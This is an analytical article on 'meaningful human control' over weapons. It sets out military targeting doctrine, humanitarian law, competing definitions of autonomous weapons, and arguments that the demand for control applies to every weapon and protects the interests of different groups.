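# Meaningful Human Control as a Constraint on Any Weapon

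## Targeting and the demand for human control

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep real control over which targets a weapon attacks and when it attacks them. The phrase entered international debate in 2013, when states and campaigners first argued about weapons that can pick their own targets. Lawyers, diplomats and roboticists have disagreed about what it means ever since. Supporters defend the demand on humanitarian grounds, citing the interests of the people an attack may harm, above all civilians but also enemy soldiers. They also hold that the demand applies to every weapon, whether or not a computer guides it.

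The demand for human control concerns two steps in an attack, which writers on the subject call the critical functions. These are selecting a target and engaging it, which means applying force to it. Control over these steps is meaningful when it satisfies the ethical and legal reasons for requiring it. For that, the person in control needs enough information, time and power to act, and most of the disagreement is about how much is enough.

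### How armed forces choose a target

Armed forces rarely choose a target in a single moment. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the work into a cycle of six phases, which begins with the commander's guidance and ends with an assessment of what the attack achieved. In between, staff put candidate targets through a series of tests. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares each test to a filter that leaves fewer candidates.

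In a hypothetical case, the enemy may be storing ammunition in a warehouse on the edge of a town. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, has already approved the broad sets of targets that staff may consider, including ammunition stores. During target discovery, analysts studying satellite images notice lorries coming and going at night and mark the building as an entity of interest. During target development, they record its location, appearance and function, and how much the enemy depends on it. The warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets, and intelligence staff check the evidence for accuracy.

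Validation comes next. The commander chairs a board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff, that checks whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would fit the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may fire. If so, the warehouse joins the list of validated targets, perhaps with a restriction on when or how it may be struck. If the building turns out to be a clinic, it goes on the no-strike list.

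Several steps remain between validating a target and attacking it. Specialists work out which weapon would suit the target and estimate the harm to people nearby. The commander ranks the warehouse against other targets and approves or refuses it. Approval puts it on the joint prioritized target list, which NATO treats as a formal order to engage. The aircrew that receives the order must obtain positive identification before releasing a weapon. This means reasonable certainty, from eyesight or sensors, that the building below is the validated target, with the right function and in the right place. After the attack, staff assess the damage and may recommend a second strike.

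All of this is deliberate targeting, which suits targets that staff know about in advance. Dynamic targeting is for targets that did not go through the cycle in time. Staff may have known about a target but been unable to find it, passed it over during planning, or not expected it at all. Suppose the crew circling over the warehouse sees a rocket launcher roll out of a wood and prepare to fire. Somebody still has to determine what it is, whether the law permits an attack and who else is nearby, but the procedures are shorter and there is often less information. The two methods can overlap. For an "on-call" target, staff plan the strike in advance without setting a time, and the crew usually carries it out using dynamic procedures once the target appears.

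Sari concludes from the targeting cycle that target selection is a chain of activities, each of which a person could in principle hand to a machine. So "who selected this target?" can have several true answers at once: the council that approved the category, the board that validated the building, the crew that identified it, and, increasingly, software.

### The law that governs an attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, regulates how parties to a war may fight. Three of its rules come up constantly.

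The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilian objects, and combatants from civilians, and to direct attacks only at military objectives and combatants. A warehouse is a lawful target if it holds ammunition but not if it holds furniture for the town's shops. In cases of doubt, NATO doctrine presumes that an object with a normally civilian purpose is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation because, in its view, customary law contains no such presumption.

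Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm that attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. If a warehouse holds a few crates of rifle rounds and forty people live next door, a bomb that would level the whole block is very hard to justify. Destroying a depot that supplies an offensive due the next morning would bring a greater military advantage, which could justify more civilian harm.

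The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also call the attack off if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive. In the warehouse case, that could mean a second look before firing, a smaller bomb, or a strike when the street is empty.

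Sari explains that the proportionality test applies to attacks on military objectives, so a commander must verify the target before applying the test. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing which particular object it will strike has therefore not finished verifying, and has no settled target to weigh the civilian harm against.

### Autonomous weapons and related systems

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (the ICRC, which acts as guardian of humanitarian law) both use versions of this definition. A June 2026 negotiating text from the Geneva talks adds "identify" before "select".

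The definition covers some fairly old weapons. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in US Navy service since 1980, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy flies over an area looking for enemy radars and dives on the ones it finds. In both cases, people decide what counts as a target. They supply a target profile, a description such as a radar signal or a vehicle shape, and the weapon attacks what matches it. Sari therefore denies that selection is fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, since people chose the category of target and the machine only finds instances of it.

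A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a tank the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous. If the pilot instead sends it into a valley to look for tanks, it is working as an autonomous weapon, even though the hardware might be identical.

Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets for people to decide on, and apply no force themselves. The Pentagon's Project Maven runs image recognition over drone video and satellite pictures to detect and classify objects. According to press reports, Israel's Habsora alerts an analyst after cross-checking telephone, image and location data, for example to confirm that a suspect telephone is at a given address. By definition, at least one human decision comes between such a system's output and the use of force. Sari warns, though,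 that some of these tools leave the operator little to do except confirm.

Shared control means that a person and a machine each perform part of the critical functions. Specialists often grade control on a scale from L1, where a person does everything, to L5, where the machine acts alone after activation.

### Where the demand came from

Roboticists started the debate. From 2004, Ronald Arkin argued that robots, which feel no fear or anger, might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Noel Sharkey replied that no foreseeable technology would make this possible, and in 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012.

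Article 36, a small British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, hosted the campaign's public launch in London on 23 April 2013. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) reports that the group published a policy paper the same day. That paper, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), is an early source of the phrase "meaningful human control". It addressed a contradiction in British policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had just promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described the move from a drone that reports a target to its supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be "entirely legal"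 provided the system assessed the legal principles properly.

Article 36 replied that the minister's promise was too weak to settle the question. Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so every weapon is already under human control in a minimal sense. The group therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and named three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why each object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) said more plainly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's instructions.

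In that formula, the words "over individual attacks" ruled out a weapon that moves from one attack to the next when each calls for fresh thought about target, context and effects. But people soon began using "meaningful human control" without those words, and could endorse the phrase while meaning quite different things by it. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the resulting readings: control over weapon systems, over the critical functions, or over single attacks.

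Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the demand to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer gives the sign, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From there they worked out what control over a technology generally involves:

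- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting;
- human action at the right time, with the possibility of stepping in later;
- accountability to some standard.

They acknowledged that this leaves the threshold open. On their account, "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs defining, and setting the threshold will be a political choice. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) likewise calls the phrase a placeholder and allows that "sufficient" or "necessary" could replace it. The vagueness probably helped states to agree on the phrase, but it also invites the complaint that an undefined demand requires very little. The best reply is that the reasons for wanting control can supply the definition, and a UN report from the same month as the London launch had already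 given most of those reasons.

Its author was Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called on states to suspend work on what he termed "lethal autonomous robotics". States took up the report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, in what Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) describes as their first discussion of fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. Heyns ranged widely, from policing to hacking, but later writers have mostly taken four concerns from him:

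- Compliance with humanitarian law. Heyns doubted that robots could make all the judgements that distinction and proportionality call for. A weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might manage. One that has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might well not.
- Responsibility. Nobody can punish a robot, and it may prove unfair or impractical to blame the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander for what it did.
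- Human dignity. Even if such weapons obeyed the law and saved lives overall, it may be wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill, and that applies to enemy fighters too.
- Peace. A state that risks machines in place of its own soldiers may resort to force more readily.

Heyns conceded that robots do not kill out of revenge or panic, and that a robot can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. But he doubted that human supervision would solve the problems. A person "on the loop", who watches the machine and can override it, may have to oversee decisions that the machine makes in nanoseconds, using data the person cannot see.

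In 2014 states moved the discussion to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty for restricting weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Experts met informally under the convention at the United Nations in Geneva each year until 2016. A Group of Governmental Experts then took over, and its work led to eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. The talks continued up to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

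### The argument in outline

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) combines Heyns's concerns into a single argument for human control. The steps of the argument follow, with the second made explicit.

1. Weapons that select and engage targets on their own raise four concerns: unlawful attacks, gaps in responsibility, affronts to human dignity, and threats to peace and stability.
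2. These concerns arise because a machine has taken over the critical functions. A weapon that merely navigates or refuels itself does not raise them in the same way.
3. Jointly, then, the concerns support keeping meaningful human control over selection and engagement.
4. Human control therefore enters the debate as an ethical and legal constraint on the use of "any weapons systems, including autonomous ones".
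5. Where a person and a machine share the critical functions, the standard for judging the arrangement is humanitarian: how it may affect the interests of people, and groups of people, who deserve ethical or legal protection.

From the first three concerns Amoroso and Tamburrini also derive three jobs for the person in control, which begin to fill the blank in "meaningful":

- the safeguard role ("fail-safe actor"): preventing unlawful harm when a weapon errs or circumstances change;
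- the responsibility role ("accountability attractor"): being someone whom others can rightly hold to account for an attack;
- the moral agency role ("moral agency enactor"): making the decision to harm a person, so that no machine makes it.

The human supervisor has no task that addresses the concern about peace, presumably because a person who supervises one attack can do little about how readily governments go to war.

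The word "jointly" in the third step lets someone who rejects the appeal to dignity, for example, accept the conclusion because of the other concerns, though the case gets weaker with each concern that is dropped. Heyns took a stricter view, arguing that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence could justify using them. The fourth step is the quickest of the five, since the concerns are about autonomous weapons and the constraint applies to all of them.

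## Why the constraint covers every weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from machines that pick their own targets and finish with a rule for every kind of weapon. Their practical motive is that states have argued for over a decade without agreeing on what "autonomous" means. A better reason is that people can lose control of a weapon that contains no computer, even while someone is still firing it.

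### The quarrel over "autonomous"

For years the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without human oversight. No weapon in service came close to meeting this definition. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Enemark suggests that the ministry had this definition in mind when it gave its assurance that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons. An earlier Lords committee had called the definition "out of step" with international usage.

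Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the British definition postpones the whole debate, because concerns about existing weapons go unexamined until there is a machine that understands orders. They also reject the ministry's related claim that anyone who knows the rules of an "automatic" weapon can foresee what it will do. A weapon's behaviour depends on its surroundings too, and fighting in a city is unpredictable.

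The American definition, by contrast, is too broad. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself. That covers the radar-hunting Harpy, but also Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's Mantis, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells and whose autonomy no state has challenged in international meetings. It arguably covers landmines too. Whether a weapon is autonomous in this sense is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone should worry about it.

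The philosopher Robert Sparrow proposed a middle way. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and that is complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. This definition better captures the weapons that trouble people. But Sparrow gives no measure of complexity, and it is unclear whether he means the complexity of the software, the sensors or the battlefield. The Harpy is also a problem for his definition, because it is a fairly simple machine but what it will hit can still be uncertain. It can circle for up to nine hours waiting for a radar signal, and in that time the enemy can move a radar next to a school.

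Even with an agreed definition, some weapons could count as either autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how they are used. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call on every target. So armed forces use the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, but they could use it as an autonomous one if they changed their procedures.

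The classification can also change during a mission. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft found twenty minutes earlier. A person has selected the group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt for them one at a time, it is uncertain whether the original selection still counts. The glossary in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, specifies that a general class of target, such as a model of tank, is not a "specific target group", but it has no entry for a group that has broken up.

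Amoroso and Tamburrini respond by giving up on a complete definition. They keep the American wording as a necessary condition for the kind of autonomy that raises moral concerns, and ask instead what kind of human control, and how much of it, people should exercise over a given weapon in a given use. They think states are more likely to agree on an answer to that question. They may well be right, but avoiding a dispute over definitions does not by itself justify applying a rule to every weapon. Negotiators would still have to explain why the rule should cover a rifle or a sea mine.

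### Control can fail without autonomy

A contact mine drifting in a shipping lane explodes against any hull that touches it. The crew that laid it chose the stretch of water but not the ship, which might be a destroyer or a ferry. A ferry's passengers are in the same danger whether or not the mine counts as autonomous. The mine is autonomous on a generous reading of the American definition, since it attacks without further human action, but not on Sparrow's, since it doesn't identify anything.

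Unguided area bombardment is a clearer case, because no machine selects anything. Suppose a commander picks a town containing three arms factories, and bomber crews aim and drop unguided bombs across the whole town in the hope of hitting them. Nobody can tell which building a given bomb will strike, so the people in charge have full authority over the attack but cannot direct the force they are using. The *indiscriminate attacks* entry in the ICRC's legal casebook lists this kind of bombing as unlawful, because an attacker may not treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one.

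Bombs that fly to coordinates raise a subtler problem. Ekelhof, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty targeting practitioners to describe a routine mission, an F-16 pilot's attack on a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to the area from which the bomb can reach them, and presses the release switch when a computer suggests it. The bomb then steers itself by satellite. In that weather the pilot will probably never see the compound, and the pilot does not gather intelligence about it or assess whether the attack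 is lawful. If the coordinates were those of a hospital, the pilot would probably have no way to tell.

Pressing a switch at a computer's suggestion, as this pilot does, looks a lot like the act that Roff and Moyes refused to call control. But the pilot also expects a particular effect on a known target, and the briefing may have given good grounds for thinking the strike lawful. Ekelhof thinks it may be better to ask whether the military organisation controls its targeting than whether the pilot does, because in a modern air force different people make the critical decisions at different points, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. This fits the chain of activities that Sari found in NATO doctrine. But control distributed in this way depends on each link, since the person who releases the bomb is in no position to notice if the analysts have misidentified the building.

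In the last case, a person fires every shot. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine someone who sits in a room and has to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what it is firing at. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, says that a poorly trained operator in the same position is a "human rubber stamp" and probably also a legal and moral scapegoat.

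Of the four cases, this one matters most for the scope of the rule. Under the American definition the weapon is not autonomous, because an operator intervenes before each shot. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would therefore permit it, and a manufacturer could make a banned weapon legal by adding a light bulb and a button. Enemark argues more generally that whether a weapon is permissible does not depend only on how autonomous it is. Handing several of a weapon's functions to software, even if not all of them, may be enough to reduce human control to an unacceptable level.

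The four cases suggest that concerns about unlawful attacks, responsibility and dignity arise when nobody is in a position to control whom a weapon hits. This can happen because a machine has taken over the critical functions, but also because of poor aim, missing information or blind obedience to a computer. One premise of the case for human control attributes the concerns to the use of machines for these functions. It needs rewording, because it gives no basis for a rule covering weapons in which no machine selects or engages targets. Reworded to cover any lack of control, the premise would support a rule for every weapon, provided that the concerns are about missing control and not about machines as such.

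### What older law requires of weapons

Delegates at The Hague wrote a rule about losing control of a weapon long before weapons had computers. Article 1 of the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". An anchored mine may stay live while its mooring holds but must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. Under Article 3, states that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit.

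This is a limited precedent for tying a weapon's legality to human control, and it had nothing to do with autonomy in the modern sense. "Control" in Article 1 can hardly mean choosing the target, since even in the first hour nobody decides which ship will hit the mine. The delegates also let anchored mines remain a danger to every ship that came near, and explained in the preamble that they could not, as things stood, forbid contact mines altogether. The convention binds states only in wars where every belligerent is a party, and according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of its history, it has never strictly applied in any war since. It also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which can detonate without contact. The same study nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

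Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, has a much wider rule. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with any means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC regards this as customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states. The rule applies to every kind of weapon, so a crude rocket fired towards a city has to pass the same test as a software-controlled drone.

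But Article 51 concerns what the weapon can do and where the attacker directs it, and doesn't mention a person's understanding. An autonomous drone that reliably struck only tanks, on an empty plain, could comply with nobody watching. So could the weapon wired to the light bulb, if the computer controlling the bulb were accurate enough. The Protocol requires attackers to be able to direct and limit the force of every weapon they use. Anyone who also claims that a person must do the directing, with some understanding of the particular attack, has to argue for that from the reasons for wanting human control.

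### The critics' dilemma

Critics can pose a dilemma for the standard of meaningful human control. If the weapons that armed forces have long used without controversy already meet the standard, it seems to add nothing to existing law. If they fail it, the standard condemns weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban.

In 2014 Sharkey's group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, set out minimum conditions for meaningful control. A commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and time to deliberate, and there must be a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, object that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that no one could call back a thrown rock. In their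 view, such conditions would arguably outlaw whole classes of weapons, going back to the sling, and still not address what is new about autonomy.

Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought on meaningful human control. One sees it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that their use complies with the existing laws of war. The other, which they call maximalist, sees it as an additional legal requirement, so a weapon that satisfied distinction and proportionality could still be illegal without it. They ask what problem remains for the extra requirement to solve, and find three candidates in the literature. Two resemble concerns that Heyns had raised, about accountability and about leaving moral judgements to machines. The third is controllability: a weapon that is legal when it works properly may be so hard to control that a single fault leads it to attack many wrong targets.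 Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between the schools, but they hold that any useful definition has to deal with all three problems.

To find such a definition, they looked at how people control weapons now. Troops entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least thirty countries have defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles, rockets or planes without anyone approving each shot. People control those by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and watching it so that they can switch it off. From these cases Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control:

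- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Design, testing and training give them effective control over how they use the weapon.

The components do not include the power to abort an attack, so a missile that nobody can recall meets the standard if a trained person understands how it will behave and where its limits are. Ekelhof's pilot can also meet it, because Horowitz and Scharre accept that no single person needs the complete picture, as long as those who rely on other people's decisions do not do so blindly and each person answers for their own part.

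A weakness of their method is that it assumes the weapons of 2015 were under meaningful control and derives the standard from them, so it was never likely to find fault with current practice. Accepted practice can be wrong, as it was when air forces accepted the area bombing of cities. Still, the standard excludes the person in the room with the light bulb, who makes no informed decision and knows nothing about the target, even if every shot happens to be lawful. This is a fair answer to the charge that a standard which accepted weapons meet must be redundant, because the first component adds a test of the person making the attack to existing law's test of the attack itself.

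Crootof is more worried about control that is too strict, and argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack should serve as an "interpretive floor". A definition of human control may add to the protection they give but should not reduce it. Suppose a commander can hit a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber may seem to involve more human control, but the guided weapon will often be safer for the attacker's own troops and for nearby civilians. A rule that led the commander to choose the bomber would defeat the purpose of humanitarian law. Crootof makes a similar point about defensive systems, which may have to fire before any human knows that a missile is coming, and about cyber defence, where waiting for approval of every action would be dangerous.

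Within that limit, Crootof welcomes the vagueness of "meaningful human control". States have long accepted equally vague bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering. They agreed on the wording first and argued about particular weapons afterwards. For example, campaigners held that anti-personnel mines were already illegal as indiscriminate weapons, and the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. A ban on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control could join these older bans and, like them, would apply to all weapons.

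The floor is hard to fault if the point of human control is to protect people from unlawful attacks, since a form of control that leads to more civilian deaths defeats that purpose. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill has less reason to accept the floor, and might tolerate some extra risk to have a human make the decision. Crootof rejects any such trade-off but gives no argument against the moral view behind it.

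### How much control, and over which use

The dilemma depends on the assumption that every weapon needs the same amount of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini deny this, and so does Enemark, who argues that different systems in different situations could meet the requirement in different ways.

A soldier who throws a rock at an enemy ten metres away can see the target, and the rock lands before much can change, so a power to call it back would be of no use. A Harpy drone may circle for hours, and what its operators knew at launch may no longer be true when it dives, so a way to call off the attack could save lives. In both cases the attacker's information should still hold when the weapon strikes, but that aim leads to different requirements for the two weapons. On this view, the committee was wrong to require of all weapons a safeguard that only some need.

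Armed forces sometimes reason this way themselves. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could operate only by finding its own targets. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let people select the target with a laser. The missile gave people too little control for that campaign, and fixing this did not require declaring the missile unlawful everywhere.

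A flexible standard can become an excuse. American officials defend their own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", on similar grounds. In a 2016 statement reported by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this risk by tying the amount of control to the three roles the person in control has to fill. Whoever proposes less control has to show that somebody can still prevent unlawful harm, answer for the attack, and make the decision to harm a person. Critics can check whether each role is filled, though this will not settle every case.

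McFarland (2018), on the ICRC's law and policy blog, also holds every weapon to the same legal and ethical constraints but reaches a very different result. People write the software in an autonomous weapon, so a weapon following that software carries out a decision someone made earlier. A commander who picks such a weapon over a manually operated one is choosing to rely on that earlier decision instead of one an operator makes at the time. McFarland considers control meaningful if human or technical measures keep the operation within the commander's intent and the law, which will only sometimes require a person watching.

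This keeps the wide scope but no longer requires a person who understands the particular attack. The programmer who wrote the recognition software two years ago cannot know that a family has since moved into the gatehouse. McFarland could fairly reply that a commander who cannot rule out such changes must not rely on the software there. But that restriction comes entirely from the existing law of attack, so "human control" would then mean only complying with that law.

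### Which reasons reach every weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is an example of a narrower rule, because it covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Designers of these systems must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unexploded ordnance or cyber capabilities, so it excludes both the drifting mine and the area bombardment. It would probably cover the light-bulb weapon as a semi-autonomous system, and the weapon would fail because the directive also requires an interface that allows operators to make informed decisions.

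The exclusions fit the directive's purpose, which is to reduce failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that could lead to unintended attacks. An unguided bomb has no recognition software that could fail. The legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions also still govern the use of mines and unguided bombs. But the exclusions would be hard to defend as a guide to when people need human control. A mine arguably fits the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon, and people at risk from a mine have as much interest in somebody controlling it as people at risk from a drone.

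The three reasons for control differ in how widely they apply. Concern about unlawful attacks applies unchanged to every weapon, because civilians need as much protection from a badly aimed bomb as from a badly trained algorithm. Article 51 already treats the two alike.

The responsibility requirement also applies to older weapons, though most meet it without much trouble. When a soldier fires a rifle, it is rarely unclear who fired it. The requirement is harder to meet when the person who fires cannot know what the weapon will hit, as in the room with the light bulb, or when the knowledge is spread across a large staff, as in the strike on the compound.

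Of the three reasons, dignity is the disputed one. If the wrong lies in a machine deciding to kill, the objection does not apply to an unguided bomb, which makes no decisions. Whether some older weapons offend dignity in another way is a separate question. McFarland suggests that those who find such reasons persuasive should ask for a minimum of human involvement as a separate requirement, instead of including it in the idea of control. The other two reasons would then support a rule for every weapon, and dignity would support an additional rule for autonomous weapons alone.

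## Whose interests human control protects

Amoroso and Tamburrini judge a partnership between operators and machines by its effects on people whose interests are "worthy of protection from ethical or legal standpoints", rather than by the number of targets it destroys, as an air force might. By that test, a fast arrangement is worse than a slow one if the speed comes from skipping a check that would have revealed a column of refugees. Applying the test requires knowing whose interests count and what each of them requires of the person in control.

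### From an interest to a duty

People have an interest in whatever affects how well their lives go, such as staying alive or keeping a house. An interest alone does not oblige anyone to do anything. An enemy gunner has an interest in not being shot, but humanitarian law permits the other side to shoot. On a common philosophical account, a person has a right when one of their interests is important enough to give someone else a duty to act or refrain from acting.

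Suppose a family is sheltering in a farmhouse beside an enemy gun. Because they are civilians, the law turns their interest in staying alive into a right not to be the object of an attack. Whoever plans or carries out an attack on the gun also owes them a duty to take precautions. Nobody can perform that duty without knowing about the family, having time to think and being able to stop the weapon, which are the conditions that make human control meaningful.

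The law requires only feasible precautions. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, however, a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall cannot plead that recalling it was not feasible. If another available weapon would have let a person step in and reduce the harm to civilians, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use that one. Otherwise an armed force could escape a duty by buying equipment that makes the duty impossible to perform.

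### The people whose interests count

Civilians have the widest protection. They lose their immunity from attack only if they take a direct part in the fighting, and only while they do so. Whether they are taking part can depend on their motives. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to give to the enemy is a lawful target during the theft, but one who steals them to sell is still protected. The attacker also has to count indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable, such as the effects of a power cut on a hospital, and to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them if circumstances permit. Someone who doesn't know where or when a weapon will strike can hardly give a useful warning. The person in control therefore needs current information about who is in the area, and either a way to stop the weapon or limits on its range and running time tight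 enough that the information stays accurate.

Fighters who are wounded, unconscious or surrendering are also immune from attack, but they can acquire this protection within seconds. States have not agreed on a single sign of surrender. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. What the operator knew at launch is of little use, so somebody has to see the soldier shortly before the strike, understand the gesture and still be able to hold fire.

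Active combatants may lawfully be killed, so their interest in survival gives them no general right against attack. The law still protects them from weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, such as lasers designed to blind. Some writers add the argument from dignity, which holds that combatants have a claim to have a human make the decision to kill them. Combatants also have an interest in mercy. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, cite the lawyer Robin Geiss's point that if machines always use as much force as the law permits, people may die whom a compassionate soldier would have spared. Nobody has a right to such mercy, but it is possible only if someone involved in the attack has the power to refuse.

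The status of property can also change. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a hotel or a lorry becomes one only through its location, its use or the enemy's plans for it, and only if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Suppose an army takes a bus to carry troops to the front and returns it the next morning. The driver who depends on it for a living and the passengers who board it have regained their protection, although the bus looks the same as it did the day before. Human control must therefore include up-to-date knowledge of how people are using an object.

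The law of attack protects the attacker's own soldiers much less, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as violence against the adversary. These soldiers depend mainly on their commanders to keep them out of the path of their own side's weapons. To do that, commanders need accurate information about the soldiers' positions and a way to stop a weapon if they move. Closer human control can also be against the soldiers' interests. For example, a rule that sent troops forward to identify every target by eye would protect other people by putting the troops in more danger.

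Unlike everyone else on this list, people protected by a defensive weapon, such as the residents of a town under rocket fire, are in danger if the weapon does not fire. They need it to fire in time, so every second an operator spends deliberating adds to their risk.

### The Red Cross case against targeting people

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban, which would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The first criterion closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Most states banned those mines in 1997, after trying for years to regulate them with fences, monitoring and time limits.

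The main argument is that a person's legal status can change quickly, and no target profile is likely to cover all the ways people show they are wounded, surrendering or not part of the fighting. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It adds that using one may breach the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The danger is greatest with swarms. A commander who sends hundreds of drones that cannot recognise surrender against an infantry company can expect them to hit many soldiers who have already surrendered, even if nobody ordered this.

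Two further arguments concern uses beyond the battlefield. Police and border guards might adopt the weapons, but human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Matching a person to a profile cannot show that force is necessary. States, armed groups and criminals could also acquire or modify the weapons for unlawful killing. The ICRC wants the weapons banned before armies come to rely on them, as blinding lasers were.

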